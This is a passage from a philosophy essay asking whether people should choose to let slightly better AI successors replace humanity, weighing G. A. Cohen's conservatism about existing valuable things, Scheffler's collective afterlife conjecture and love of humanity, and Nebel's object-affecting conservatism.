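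None of this was written about AI successors, but it is easy to extend to them. Shiller's designers would go through human nature and leave its defects out of the next species. This is a reasonable way to design a tool, but McPherson could object that people who treat their whole species this way have stopped regarding anything about it as settled, and that no list of improvements, however long, would satisfy them.

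I doubt this strand gives much protection, however. People might press the button once, sadly and with gratitude for the human past, without any wish to master everything. And if succession were inevitable, as Sutton believes, the story of Gethsemane would seem to support letting it happen. The idea of accepting the given is a clearer objection to designing our successors than to accepting our own end. In the button case people choose that end, so the strand does count against pressing, but how much it counts depends a good deal on the spirit in which they press.

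Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, justifies this kind of conservatism more simply, on the grounds that people who always strive for something better may live less happily than people who are content with what they have. This is good advice about houses and marriages. But it only supports being content in general, and a generally contented person could still make one exception and choose to hand over to AI successors.

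### The limits Cohen sets

Cohen declined to say how large an improvement has to be before it outweighs his bias. In a draft that circulated in 2007, he wrote that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into a cake than about the proportions. Harry Brighouse (2007), in his post *The Truth in Conservatism*, objected that the relative importance of values is also a philosophical question, and is exactly what people need to know when they have to act. Thomas Hurka agreed in a comment on the post that philosophers compare values in general terms, but suggested that they may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons.

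So nobody can calculate from Cohen's paper how much better the successors would have to be. His examples give a rough indication, because he describes the replacements as "slightly" or "somewhat" better, as we described the successors in the button case. If the bias is ever decisive, it should be when the gain is this small. But a small gain for each of billions of beings over thousands of years is large in total, and Cohen's statue examples don't cover gains of that size.

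The limit Cohen cared about most concerns justice. He wanted to conserve things that have value, and injustice has none, so its age is no reason to keep it. He was conservative only about matters other than justice, and he opposed the political right because he thought it conserved injustice. Pugh and colleagues report that, for Cohen, justice always outweighs the conservative bias. His argument therefore doesn't support keeping a caste system as part of the human heritage.

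A successionist can't use this exception before anyone presses the button, because there are no successors yet to be treated unjustly. Shiller thinks we owe something to later generations, and Cohen's bias would have to give way if we owed it to them as a matter of justice. But if nobody presses the button, no AI can complain that it was denied a place in the world. If conscious AIs already existed and humans were keeping land and energy from them, those AIs would have claims of their own.

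McPherson sees a tension in Cohen's views. Cohen thought justice required removing inequalities that come from brute luck. Our natural talents are a matter of luck, but they are also a large part of what is given. McPherson would resolve the tension by requiring only that everyone have enough. Cohen could instead give justice priority, and Pugh and colleagues think he would then have a strong argument for some genetic enhancement. That argument would not support replacing humans, because a person born with a frail body is not compensated when a sturdier being takes over after the last human has died.

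### Is the bias about the value of outcomes?

Bader distinguishes two ways to understand Cohen. On the first reading, existing things have extra value because they exist, and we should count that value when we compare outcomes. On the second, they have no extra value, but they have a status that requires us to treat them in certain ways. Cohen sometimes writes as if he meant the second, as when he says it is not right to treat what exists as a mere means. But Bader thinks he intends the first, because Cohen wants his view to be compatible with consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by the value of their outcomes. Cohen also thinks the bias toward existing things can help decide which of two existing things to save, and can require people to preserve a thing, not merely refrain from destroying it.

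On this reading, call the value of the existing thing x, the value of its replacement y, and the extra value of the existing thing Δ(x). We should replace it only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose a world with humans is worth 100, the successors' world would be worth 105, and the fact that humanity already exists adds 10 in favor of keeping it. The gain from replacing humanity is 5, which is less than 10, so people should not press the button. If the successors' world were worth 115, the gain would be 15, and they should press it.

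Bader's main objection is that once someone has pressed the button, the successors will exist too, and their existence will add value to them as well. If it also adds 10, their world is worth 115, while the lost human world was worth only 110. So people should dread the replacement beforehand, but anyone looking back on it should be glad. Cohen could refuse to count the extra 10 in advance, because it depends on the choice people are making, but it is harder to see why anyone should ignore it afterwards. As Quigley notes, Cohen accepted that his view favours keeping a newly created thing over restoring the old one, and regarded this as a shortcoming. If a civilisation pressed the button by mistake and later learned how to bring humans back in place of the successors, this bias would count against doing so.

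The outcome reading also has an odd consequence if succession is inevitable. According to Bader, Cohen applies the bias to things that will exist whatever we choose, including future things. If AIs are certain to replace us, the bias covers them as much as it covers humans, and as long as the two have equal extra value, there is no particular value to regret losing. Yet most people would surely regret the end of humanity at least as much if they could not prevent it.

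Bader asks whether existence, if it adds to the value of good things, also makes bad things worse, which would give us a special reason to get rid of them. Cohen does not say. Humanity has many long-established vices, and if their existence counted extra against them, that would cancel part of the 10 points in our example.

Bader would prefer to say that existing things have a status that people must respect. Giving the bearers of value extra value does not stop us treating them as vessels, because it only increases the value they hold. In the button case, if Cohen's reason is an amount of value, it has to be weighed against the successors' happiness, and twenty billion happy AIs could easily outweigh it. But the successors can't outweigh it by numbers alone if the reason is respect for what exists, and the status they would acquire later is no reason to create them now.

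But respect is a less natural basis for keeping humanity going. Pressing the button kills nobody, and we can respect a childless couple without insisting that they have children. The outcome reading more easily explains why people should act to continue something that would otherwise end peacefully. A defender of humanity would want both advantages, and I don't think Cohen's paper provides both.

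### What the button would destroy

The statue is a misleading comparison in one respect, because someone smashes it, whereas everyone alive when people press the button lives out a full life. The bias toward existing valuable things doesn't cover the children who would otherwise have been born either, because they don't yet exist and whether they ever will depends on the choice. If individual people are the only existing valuable things at stake, Cohen's argument gives no reason not to press the button. Pugh and colleagues raise a similar problem about genetic changes to future people. They point out that particular humans exist, but unless "humanity" is also an existing thing, the argument applies only to changes we make to ourselves.

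The best answer comes from Cohen's own college, All Souls, which has outlived all its early fellows. Suppose the present fellows stop electing new ones and, after another fifty years, leave the buildings to a livelier research institute. Nobody dies early or loses a fellowship, but the college no longer exists. Cohen would certainly have regarded that as the loss of a valuable thing. So he already accepts that something can continue to exist, and be worth keeping, while all its members are replaced.

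There is a fair case that humanity is such a thing, though Cohen does not say so. It had a beginning, it has a history, and it continues by replacing its members. It is much more loosely organized than a college, since it has no statutes and no one elects its members. People who find it too loose can apply the argument to smaller things that would end with humanity, such as families, languages, religions and football clubs. Many of these are old and valuable, and their value can't lie only in the people in them, because those people all expect to die while the thing itself goes on.

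It is less clear whether the argument can protect human *values*. Cohen tells us to conserve things that have value, not value itself, whereas "human values" are standards and commitments, such as the belief that it is wrong to humiliate people. If we think of a standard as abstract, like a theorem, then it never came into existence and the button can't destroy it. Humiliating people might still be wrong when nobody is left who thinks so.

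A set of values is a better candidate for conservation when we think of it as something that people hold, teach to their children and argue about. Sass gives the example of a country's constitution, which may have value for its own sake because it embodies the nation's ideals, even though it isn't a particular piece of parchment. A constitution has a date and a history, and a country can lose it. Sass also thinks it can make sense to replace a constitution as times change. A community's moral outlook is similar, though nobody drafted it, and McPherson counts moral precepts among the things we have inherited from earlier generations.

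On this extension of Cohen's view, human values, like a constitution, are worth keeping as part of the life of the people and institutions that embody them. Storing a correct description of them would keep none of what he cared about, just as an archive of its minutes would not keep All Souls in existence. Even if no one pressed the button and humans survived under an AI that ruled by its own standards, they would lose the practice of running their common life by theirs. This practice is old and, despite its failures, valuable, so Cohen's argument would give people a reason to keep it even if the AI governed somewhat better.

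## Scheffler: why what we value needs a human future

Cohen's argument gives people a reason to keep a college, a language or a moral outlook that already exists. None of these lasts unless new people keep joining it, and Cohen wrote little about why anyone alive today should mind if people stopped joining. Samuel Scheffler asks how our own lives would change if we knew that no one would live after us. If the last generations would lose heart, dying out would harm them more than Shiller assumes. Their distress might also be a sound response to a real loss, which would give people a reason to keep humanity going even if they could learn to bear its end.

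### The doomsday and infertility scenarios

Suppose you will live to a normal age, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. This doomsday scenario doesn't shorten your life, so if the news upsets you, you must care about something besides your own experiences. Scheffler expects that most of us would feel profound dismay. Few people would be indifferent because they won't be there to see it, and few would first weigh the end of all love and creativity against the end of all torture and injustice.

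Some of this dismay is easy to explain, since everyone you love who outlives you will die violently within a month of your death. To exclude that source of dismay, Scheffler borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and the last recorded birth was more than twenty-five years ago. Nobody dies early in this scenario, but no new people are born. James imagines most people sinking into apathy, and the British government in her novel opens porn shops to keep them interested in sex in case the infertility proves temporary.

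Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is a more cautious version of this picture. By "collective afterlife" he means the life of humanity after one's own death, as distinct from a personal afterlife, which he doesn't believe in. He conjectures that if people knew humanity was about to end, they would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reasons to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them.

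Cancer research is the clearest example. A cure may be generations away, and most of the people it would help are not yet born, so researchers in an infertile world would have little to work for. Novelists and scholars would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a tradition would know it was about to end. Scheffler is less sure that reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal would lose its value. But he suspects that we enjoy even these partly as episodes in a human life, which we think of as having a place in a chain of generations. Winning at Monopoly might keep its appeal, but only because it never really mattered. Friendship would still matter a good deal, and relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever.

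Scheffler observes that people take their own mortality much more calmly than they would take the end of humanity. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, yet world leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it, and cancer researchers work willingly on cures they don't expect to live to see. He concludes that in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because our ability to value other things depends more on it.

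The infertility scenario is quite close to the button, except that infertility takes people by surprise. Scheffler doubts that the surprise explains much. He thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start, and that guaranteed care in old age would not reconcile them to humanity's end. A more important difference is that nobody takes humanity's place in either of his scenarios, so they don't show how people would feel if good successors were arriving.

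### Would people really lose heart?

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who both commented on the lectures, expect a milder reaction. *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Hiller, 2023) summarises Wolf's view that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present lives, and that this would motivate them to live well. Frankfurt argues that we value music, friendship and creative work partly for their own sake, so a painter would still have good reason to paint. He also expects people to respond to the news in different ways, according to *How the Afterlife Matters*, Oxford University Press's study questions on his essay.

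Scheffler accepts some of this, but replies that these activities are less self-contained than they look. Friends usually have things to do and talk about besides the friendship, and if those things lose their point, the friendship may suffer. Artists tend to have an audience in mind, even when working out a drum solo they never plan to perform. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, concludes that the two sides often disagree only about how many activities would keep their value and how much they would keep.

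A partial collapse would still make Shiller's "gradual petering out" much less comfortable. But if we count it only as a harm to the last generations, it does little to settle whether we should hand over to AI successors. Even complete despair would last for one human lifetime or a little longer, while the gains would continue for as long as the successors existed, so a total utilitarian would accept that trade.

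The evidence for the conjecture is also thin. Scheffler grants that James's speculations have no special authority. Hiller points out that people in the novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them, which is an ordinary selfish motive. In Alfonso Cuarón's film version, a child is born at the end and the factions go on fighting, so the lack of children may not have caused the breakdown.

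Around 1960, some Americans were calm about nuclear war because they expected to survive and rebuild. This may look like another counterexample to the conjecture, but it is roughly what Scheffler would predict, since they were not calm about human extinction. Altshuler recounts that a report for the Eisenhower administration presented nuclear war as a chance for heroism, and that *Life* and *Time* ran stories in 1961 about Americans leaving their bunkers after a few days to rebuild. This optimism alarmed the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who replied that a nuclear war would leave nobody to remember the heroes.

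Psychologists and economists have studied related attitudes more systematically, with mixed results. Hiller reports that most of them agree people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and our consumer choices suggest the same. But research on what the psychologist Erik Erikson called generativity finds that concern for later generations tends to deepen as people age, partly because they want to leave something behind. A database search in July 2023 found 1,205 publications with the word "generativity" in their title or abstract. Neither discounting nor generativity is the same as a reaction to extinction, however. Many people neglect their health for decades and are then horrified by a diagnosis. People might likewise neglect the distant future and still be devastated to learn that there won't be one.

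### Do strangers matter more to us than we do?

Hiller mainly targets the claim that future strangers matter more to us than our own survival. We live calmly knowing that we will die and others will live on after us, but we would be horrified to learn that nobody will. In that case we would lose both ourselves and our successors, so our horror doesn't show which loss is worse.

Hiller gives the example of a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Suppose having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having only oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because the traveller dies. Losing the apples reduces the value by 10, and then losing the oranges reduces it by 100. This doesn't show that the oranges are worth ten times as much as the apples, because the same reasoning would favour the apples if the traveller had lost the oranges first.

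A fair test would offer people a choice between living on indefinitely with no successors and dying at the usual age with successors. Hiller suspects that many would choose to live on, but calls this an armchair conjecture. In the Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston proposes a different test, asking us to imagine that everyone we love is in a prison that will be bombed within the hour. We can save them, but then a doomsday device will wipe out humanity once they have all died naturally. Johnston finds that when he adjusts such cases to make them fair, he no longer knows what he would choose. He also explains our calm about ordinary death differently. We have always cared for people as mortals, and so have partly come to terms with losing them, whereas we don't think of the species as having a familiar lifespan.

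These objections seem to me to defeat the comparison, or at least to leave it unproved, but the case against the button doesn't need it. Everyone alive when people decide will die of old age whether or not they press it, so they never have to choose between themselves and future people. They can't save themselves, but they still have good reason to protect those who come after them. Hiller replies to a similar point that if we would care much less about future people if we could live indefinitely, our concern for them may not be deep. That may be so, but we can't live indefinitely, so we still have this reason to protect them.

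### Would it be a mistake to lose confidence?

Suppose the conjecture is true. It is still only a claim about how people would feel and behave, and they might be wrong to feel that way. Scheffler therefore separates three kinds of dependence:

- Attitudinal: things matter to us less if we lose our belief in the collective afterlife.
- Evaluative: things really are less valuable if there is no collective afterlife.
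- Justificatory: we have good reason to attach importance to things only if there is a collective afterlife.

The conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal claim. To connect it with the others, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being that offers to restore people's confidence, either by giving humanity a future again or by giving people a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Most of us would not think these equally good, which suggests that we already take the worth of our activities to depend on an actual future. Scheffler acknowledges that this doesn't prove we are right.

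In an infertile world, people would clearly be right to give up some projects, such as cancer research. Scheffler is less certain about a historian who no longer sees the point of a planned study of Bulgarian military history. The historian may be making a mistake, because the past is as interesting as it ever was. But Scheffler is tempted to say that the historian has discovered that the study's value depended on its place in a continuing human history.

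Simone de Beauvoir argued for a similar dependence without relying on imagined reactions. As Altshuler explains her early work, a finished project is only a starting point that other people can take up or ignore. Engineers build bridges hoping that others will use them. Anyone who takes on a project is committed to its being meaningful, and it stays meaningful only if others can carry it further. This gives the conjecture some independent support, though the argument doesn't require the others to be human.

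Johnston objects that such dependence could ruin every human life, including ours. He starts from Scheffler's boldest statement, that humanity must have a future for the very idea of things mattering to stay secure. But he argues that some futures would be about as demoralising as no future at all, such as one in which our descendants fought across the galaxy as rival mafia families or did nothing except appear in reality shows. So anyone who accepts Scheffler's statement should probably also accept that one generation can live valuable lives only if some later generation does.

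But humanity will end one day. Call the last generation N. Nobody comes after N, so its members don't live valuable lives. The only people after generation N − 1 are those in N, so generation N − 1 doesn't live valuable lives either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return has to come from later investors. He concludes that the premise must be false. His explanation is that the joy of eating, dancing, talking with friends or making love is a proper response to something good, whatever happens later.

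Johnston is right about the bold statement, and Scheffler would do better without it. But Johnston's argument doesn't defeat the more modest conjecture that only some of the value in a life depends on later generations. On that view, the last people can still have their friends and their music. Their lives are poorer than ours but not worthless, so the argument fails at its first step and doesn't extend to the generation before.

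Scheffler has more trouble explaining why we don't despair already. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. We laugh because that is billions of years away, but if humanity's end in a century would undermine our projects, it isn't obvious why its end in the far future wouldn't undermine them too. Scheffler suggests that we don't know how to fit such enormous spans of time into our thinking about what matters. A simpler answer is that few projects need humanity to last forever. A cure for cancer that saved lives for ten thousand years would have done what its discoverers hoped for, even if nobody was alive afterwards to remember them.

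### Valuing something and wanting it to last

So far the human future has mattered because it supports what people do now. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to have a future, as well as having certain emotions and reasons for action. He describes this link between valuing a thing and wanting it preserved as "something approaching a conceptual connection". If a man said he valued a friendship but didn't care whether it survived until Tuesday, we would doubt him. People who make wills act on the same concern, because they want what they care about to do well when they can no longer look after it.

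Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that the connection is so close. Cholbi separates two claims that are easy to confuse:

- To value something is to want to help preserve it.
- To want to help preserve something is to value it.

Scheffler's argument depends on the claim that valuing something involves wanting to preserve it. But a person could deny this without misunderstanding the word "value". For example, we can think childhood is a valuable stage of life without wanting to remain children. The converse claim, that wanting to preserve something involves valuing it, is much harder to deny, but consequentialists can accept it. They want to preserve good things because doing so means there will be more good in the world.

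The childhood example isn't decisive. People who value childhood don't want their own to last forever, but most of them would be sorry if nobody ever had one again. Scheffler can also allow a few exceptions, since he claims only something approaching a conceptual connection.

Cholbi's broader criticism is more serious. People who care only about the total amount of good experience also have strong reason to hope humanity continues, because a longer human future could contain more of it. Our horror at extinction therefore doesn't show that we are conservative about value. This is true of both of Scheffler's scenarios, because no other beings take humanity's place in either. But the two outlooks differ over the button, which people who care only about the total have reason to press. Anyone troubled by the thought of pressing it probably also cares about something else.

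In *One Life to Lead* (2025), Scheffler argues that attachment is essential to leading a human life. We can recognise the value of any number of things, but we can value only some of them, because valuing takes emotional investment. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in February 2026, reports Scheffler's view that special concern for the people close to us is part of valuing those relationships and "is not a form of bias". Someone who wanted to be safe from loss would have to value nothing. Nagel finds the book unusually attentive to how people live, but wishes Scheffler had said more about how much impartiality morality still requires of people with such attachments.

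Scheffler makes a similar case about time. Most people would rather have had two hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. Derek Parfit thought this irrational, because two hours of pain are worse than one whenever they happen. Scheffler replies that we can prepare for tomorrow's pain or try to prevent it, while the only fitting response to yesterday's is relief that it is over. He thinks it is reasonable to have different attitudes to past and future because we live through time in one direction and can act only on what lies ahead.

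Scheffler uses grief as an example. It can seem disloyal to stop grieving, because the dead stay dead. He argues that the bereaved always had reasons to get on with their lives, and that these gradually prevail even though the reason to grieve remains. This may be too hopeful a model for the last humans, because many of the plans that help a widow recover, such as seeing her grandchildren grow up or finishing a garden that others will enjoy, depend on there being people in the future.

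### Four reasons to want future generations

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* Scheffler describes four kinds of reason, all of them rooted in attachments that people already have.

- Reasons of love come from our attachment to humanity itself. A woman without children might be deeply saddened to learn that humanity will die out in three hundred years, much as she would be by bad news about a friend.
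- Reasons of interest come from our wish to do things that are worth doing. A volunteer at the local library wants the work to be part of something that will continue, and it can't continue without later generations.
- Reasons of valuation come from our attachment to other things that would end with humanity. Someone who loves good singing and hilarious jokes has a reason to want there to be people who will sing and tell them.
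- Reasons of reciprocity come from mutual dependence. Future people need us to leave them a habitable planet, and we need them if much of what we do is to have its full value, so we owe them something in return.

Scheffler also accepts beneficence as a reason, but a duty to promote welfare applies to us whether or not we are attached to anyone, and it favours whichever future contains the most well-being. The four reasons support a more specific desire for the chain of human generations to continue and for people to be able to flourish, rather than for as many happy beings as possible. Scheffler also hopes these reasons will motivate people more than beneficence does. He argues in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* that humanity will survive its present dangers only if enough people have a strong and stable motivation to deal with them.

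Scheffler's reasons don't all count equally against pressing the button. Reciprocity seems to me to add little, because if people press it, there will be no later humans whom they have failed to repay. The reasons of valuation depend on whether the successors would sing and tell jokes, and whether that would be the same as humans doing so. Love is the hardest to satisfy with a replacement, since people who love something rarely want to exchange it for a better one.

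Reasons of interest raise a different difficulty, because they can look selfish. Wolf and Frankfurt thought that the conjecture gives each of us a self-regarding reason to hope that humanity survives, since our own lives would otherwise go badly, and so does not reveal the limits of our egoism. Johnston adds in the Boston Review that such a reason might extend only a few generations ahead. The philosopher Hilary Greaves finds it somewhat grotesque to worry about our own sense of purpose when the happiness of quadrillions of people may be at stake. Scheffler answers that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that in that case reasons of interest add nothing to the other reasons.

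Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, suggests a way to avoid the problem. He thinks we should care about humanity's future because we are attached to it, not because contributing to it gives our lives meaning. A retired bus driver who contributes nothing to the distant future may still be attached to it. This makes love the most important of the four reasons, so it matters a good deal what people love when they love humanity.

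### What people love when they love humanity

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that we love humanity as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, and not merely as a biological species. If humans survived for another million years, well fed and healthy, but forgot every language, song and story and never made new ones, the biological species would have done very well, but most of what Wallace thinks we love would be gone.

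On this view, we love humanity itself rather than each of its future members, and we care that there will be people because humanity can't continue without them. We can't love particular people who don't exist yet, and Wallace denies that our reasons of love are directly about their individual fates. This fits the button case well, because pressing the button would end the humanity we love without harming any particular future person.

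Wallace's account also gives a reason to be careful with human enhancement. Nearly everything people find meaningful depends in some way on our biological limits. A marathon would be dull if everyone could run as fast as a car. If we changed those limits too much, the activities might survive in name but lose the value they have for us. So on Wallace's view, people could lose much of what they love about humanity without dying out.

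Andrea Sauchelli (2025) defends a qualified version of the claim that we love humanity. Sauchelli compares our reactions to a series of possible futures and concludes that we have a direct concern for humanity's survival and flourishing, which we can properly call love. The directness matters because, if we cared about humanity only as an audience for our projects, any attentive audience would do. But Sauchelli's argument relies on our reactions to imagined cases, so it is open to some of the doubts that Hiller raises about Scheffler's.

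Scheffler describes what we care about as the continuation of "the causal and temporal chain of generations". Crocker (2021) doubts that the familiar causal links, such as birth and upbringing, are so important, and argues that we would and should care about later generations, for Scheffler's reasons, even if they came about in a very unfamiliar way. If Crocker is right, a new way of producing people need not break the chain. But it doesn't follow that anyone we produced would belong to humanity in Wallace's sense, because that also depends on whether the meanings continue.

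### From attachment to reason

Greaves's most important objection is that Scheffler's account only describes what people are attached to. Someone who asks why we should worry about future generations learns that we do in fact love humanity, and can then ask why we should love it. Greaves thinks Scheffler's reasons are strongest when we treat them as moral reasons that rest on the more basic fact that future people matter. Utilitarians already accept that fact, and they can love humanity too.

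Greaves has a point about motivation. Scheffler sometimes writes as though utilitarians were moved only by sympathy and duty, when many of them plainly care about humanity in the way he describes. But the reasons still differ. Suppose you can visit either a friend in hospital or a stranger who would enjoy the visit slightly more. If you say "she's my friend", most of us would accept that as a good reason to visit her, not just a report of your state of mind. Nor is it an appeal to total welfare, which would favour visiting the stranger. People who, out of love for humanity, refuse to press the button are reasoning in a similar way.

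Not every attachment gives a reason like this. A man may be devoted to a family feud that his great-grandfather began, and if nobody carries it on, he will have lost something that has shaped his life. That hardly gives him a reason to teach his sons to hate the neighbours, because the feud, unlike friendship, isn't worth valuing. So people's love of humanity gives them a reason to preserve it only if humanity is worth loving. Wallace allows that humanity may have a value that doesn't depend on our attachment to it, and Cohen's account of particular valuable things is one attempt to say what that value is. Scheffler adds an explanation of why those who love humanity have a further reason to preserve it, beyond the one that Cohen would offer to everybody.

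That further reason doesn't depend on the afterlife conjecture. Suppose the button came with a pill that let the last generations face the end cheerfully, so that nobody lost heart and their well-being didn't suffer. People who love humanity would still hesitate to take it, just as parents would hesitate to take a pill that stopped them minding what became of their children. It would be odd for them, while deciding, to think that the pill removed their reason to keep humanity going.

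## Objections to both accounts and later versions of the view

Cohen's rule protects anything that exists and has final value, while Scheffler's protects only valuable things that we ourselves value. Nebel argues that Cohen's rule protects too much and Scheffler's too little, and proposes another version based on what is good for the thing itself.

### What Cohen's rule protects by mistake

If a beautiful chalk drawing on a pavement is valuable for its own sake, Cohen's rule implies that we have a reason to make it last as long as possible, for example by coating it with a clear varnish that would preserve it forever. Nebel thinks we have no such reason, though we might be sorry when the rain washes the drawing away.

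Cohen's answer, given about bonfires and shooting stars, is that some things disappear by nature. Nebel objects that if we let the drawing fade because varnish would make it less beautiful, we seem to care more about its beauty than about the drawing, which is the mistake Cohen warned against. But Cohen can oppose the varnish without appealing to beauty. He wanted All Souls to remain what it is, and a pavement drawing under permanent varnish is no longer quite a pavement drawing. Someone who loves wild birds can refuse to cage one for a similar reason.

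A successionist might say that humanity resembles a pavement drawing because it was always going to end. Humanity will end one day, as will every cathedral. But pavement artists expect their drawings to fade, whereas nothing about humanity sets a date by which it should end.

Nebel's next case is sensory pleasure. If you are lying in the sun and could exchange the pleasant sensation for a slightly better one, you have no reason to keep the first, even though it exists and is good for its own sake. Nebel limits the case to mere sensations, because a parent would not trade delight in a child's success for greater delight in a meal. Cohen's best answer is that his rule covers only things that deserve cherishing, and nobody cherishes a mere sensation. This is plausible, but he would have to give up the first step of his argument, that everything with intrinsic value deserves cherishing, and explain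 which things do. People, colleges and languages would surely qualify, so the case does little to weaken a defence of humanity.

We can also care about a kind of pleasure without caring about any one instance of it. Nebel suggests that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, they would have something to regret even if they felt better overall. Pressing the button might be regrettable in a similar way if the successors' pleasures were greater than ours but of different kinds.

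Cohen's rule has the most trouble with cases where we could restore something we have lost. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is missing. Suppose someone finds a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes, which is worth reading, and could recover the original by destroying the fake. Nebel thinks we should want the original back, but Cohen's rule favours the fake because it exists. Or suppose All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Once these changes had happened, Cohen's rule would favour keeping the record label over restoring the old college.

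Quigley points out that these examples are too easy, because the fake and the record label seem worse than the originals. In a fair test, the new All Souls would be exactly as good as the old one. Many fellows would still want the old one back, though a century later their successors might reasonably prefer the new college they knew. Cohen's best answer is to appeal to personal valuing, since the fellows miss their own college. But he would then concede that much of the conservative impulse comes from attachment. Until people press the button, Cohen's rule gives everyone a reason not to press it, provided humanity counts as an existing thing.

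These cases reflect a gap in the argument that caring about a thing gives you reason to keep it. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana in the course of acquiring another of hers, which you prize just as much and for the same reason. Nebel doubts that you clearly have more to regret than if you had swapped one banknote for another. Quigley recounts Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who loves making new paintings and has no interest in maximising the amount of art in the world, but doesn't much care about preserving art either. Jill isn't a conservative, even though she cares about paintings rather than an abstract quantity of value.

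### What Scheffler's rule leaves out

Scheffler's rule handles all these cases better. We value a pavement drawing partly because it won't last. We don't become attached to single sensations. We also stay attached to a lost college for some time before we grow attached to its replacement. Nebel finds this account more plausible than Cohen's, but incomplete.

Nebel doesn't value Slavic literature or your children, but would still have a reason to prevent their destruction. Quigley is convinced that the reason is the harm their loss would do to the people who value them. But suppose the loss would make way for something you would come to value more, leaving you slightly better off overall. Nebel thinks other people should still prevent the loss if they easily can, and harm to you doesn't explain why.

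Respect for other people better explains why we have reason to preserve what they value than concern for their welfare does. If, while you are at work, a neighbour swaps your dog for one you will eventually love slightly more, you may be no worse off on balance, but the neighbour has still overridden an attachment that was yours to keep or give up. Respect for other people does not explain why we would have reason to save a great painting or an ecosystem that nobody has ever appreciated, and Nebel thinks we have reason to save those too.

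The other difficulty concerns things we have never encountered. Scheffler holds that valuing requires attachment, and attachment requires acquaintance. This explains why a better replacement doesn't attract us in the same way, since nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. But it also implies that we can't value a distant planet or an unvisited wilderness, and Nebel thinks we have reason not to destroy these even to make way for more beautiful ones. Nor could we value admirable parts of our heritage that vanished before we were born. A defender might reply that we are attached to our thoughts of such things, but we can also be attached to thoughts of the future, so what already exists would lose its special status.

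Quigley proposes replacing acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees. People can remain familiar with a childhood home after its demolition, or become familiar with a dream home by spending years designing it. Quigley accepts that people who have designed a dream home in this way have a special reason to build it rather than a slightly better one. Quigley also doubts that everyday conservatism extends to distant planets, since most people happily eat factory-farmed pigs and cows, which have a much stronger claim to moral concern.

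Acquaintance is not a problem in the button case, because everyone who takes part in the decision knows humanity well. Under Scheffler's rule, those who value humanity have a reason not to press the button, and anyone else has only an indirect reason, which is to respect that attachment. Quigley's amendment slightly strengthens the case for handing over, because an engineer who had spent thirty years imagining the successors in detail would have a similar reason to create them.

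### Preserving a thing for its own good

Nebel's own version, object-affecting conservatism, depends on two ideas. A thing has status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as people are. A thing has a good of its own if events can be better or worse for it. If a thing has status-value and would be better off surviving, that benefit is our reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something equally worth caring about.

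Suppose doctors can cure a sick man of forty, or let him die and create a new man who will be just as happy. The cure would make the first man's life better as a whole. Nebel accepts the common view that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing, because if the second man never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was worse. So the doctors have a reason to cure the first man for his own sake, and they have no such reason to create the second. This also explains why a replacement leaves something to regret, since the first man loses years of life that nothing in the second man's life can restore.

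The rule fits most of the earlier cases. Scrubbing out a pavement drawing an hour after the artist finishes is bad for the drawing, but letting it fade naturally may not be. Pleasure is good for the person who feels it, but nothing is good or bad for the pleasure itself. A distant planet is no worse off if nobody admires it. The rule also leaves out things not worth caring about, such as the Nazi Party. Events can go well for the party, but that gives nobody a reason to preserve it.

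Restoration is still a hard case, since both the old college and the new one may be worth caring about. Quigley objects that the old college has already been harmed, so Nebel's rule should, if anything, favour the new one. Quigley also wonders why we should call the view conservative when we could simply say that people, ecosystems and works of art have moral claims on us.

The most doubtful part of Nebel's account is the idea that things without feelings have a good of their own. Nebel supports it with ordinary judgements, such as that dumping radioactive waste in an ecosystem is bad for it and bulldozing it is worse, or that breaking a promise is bad for a friendship and ending it is worse. Someone could reply that only sentient beings have a good, and that talk of what is good or bad for other things is figurative. Nebel prefers the broader view but doesn't insist on it.

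If only sentient beings have a good of their own, Nebel's version gives no reason not to press the button, because nobody dies early. But if friendships and institutions have one too, humanity might also have one, and Nebel's version could then give a reason not to press.

### Does humanity have a good of its own?

We often talk as though humanity has a good of its own, distinct from the good of its members. Most people would say that losing all the world's libraries would be bad for humanity, even if everyone alive had stopped reading. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of the people in it. If avoiding extinction from climate change meant giving up meat, travel and washing machines, humanity would last longer, but its present members would live worse.

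A sceptic could describe climate change as a conflict between present people and the later people who will exist and suffer from it, without mentioning humanity's own good. The button can't be described this way, because if people press it, the humans who would have come later never exist to lose anything. Apart from any distress to the living, if pressing the button is bad for anything human, it must be bad for humanity itself or for the languages, institutions and traditions that end with it.

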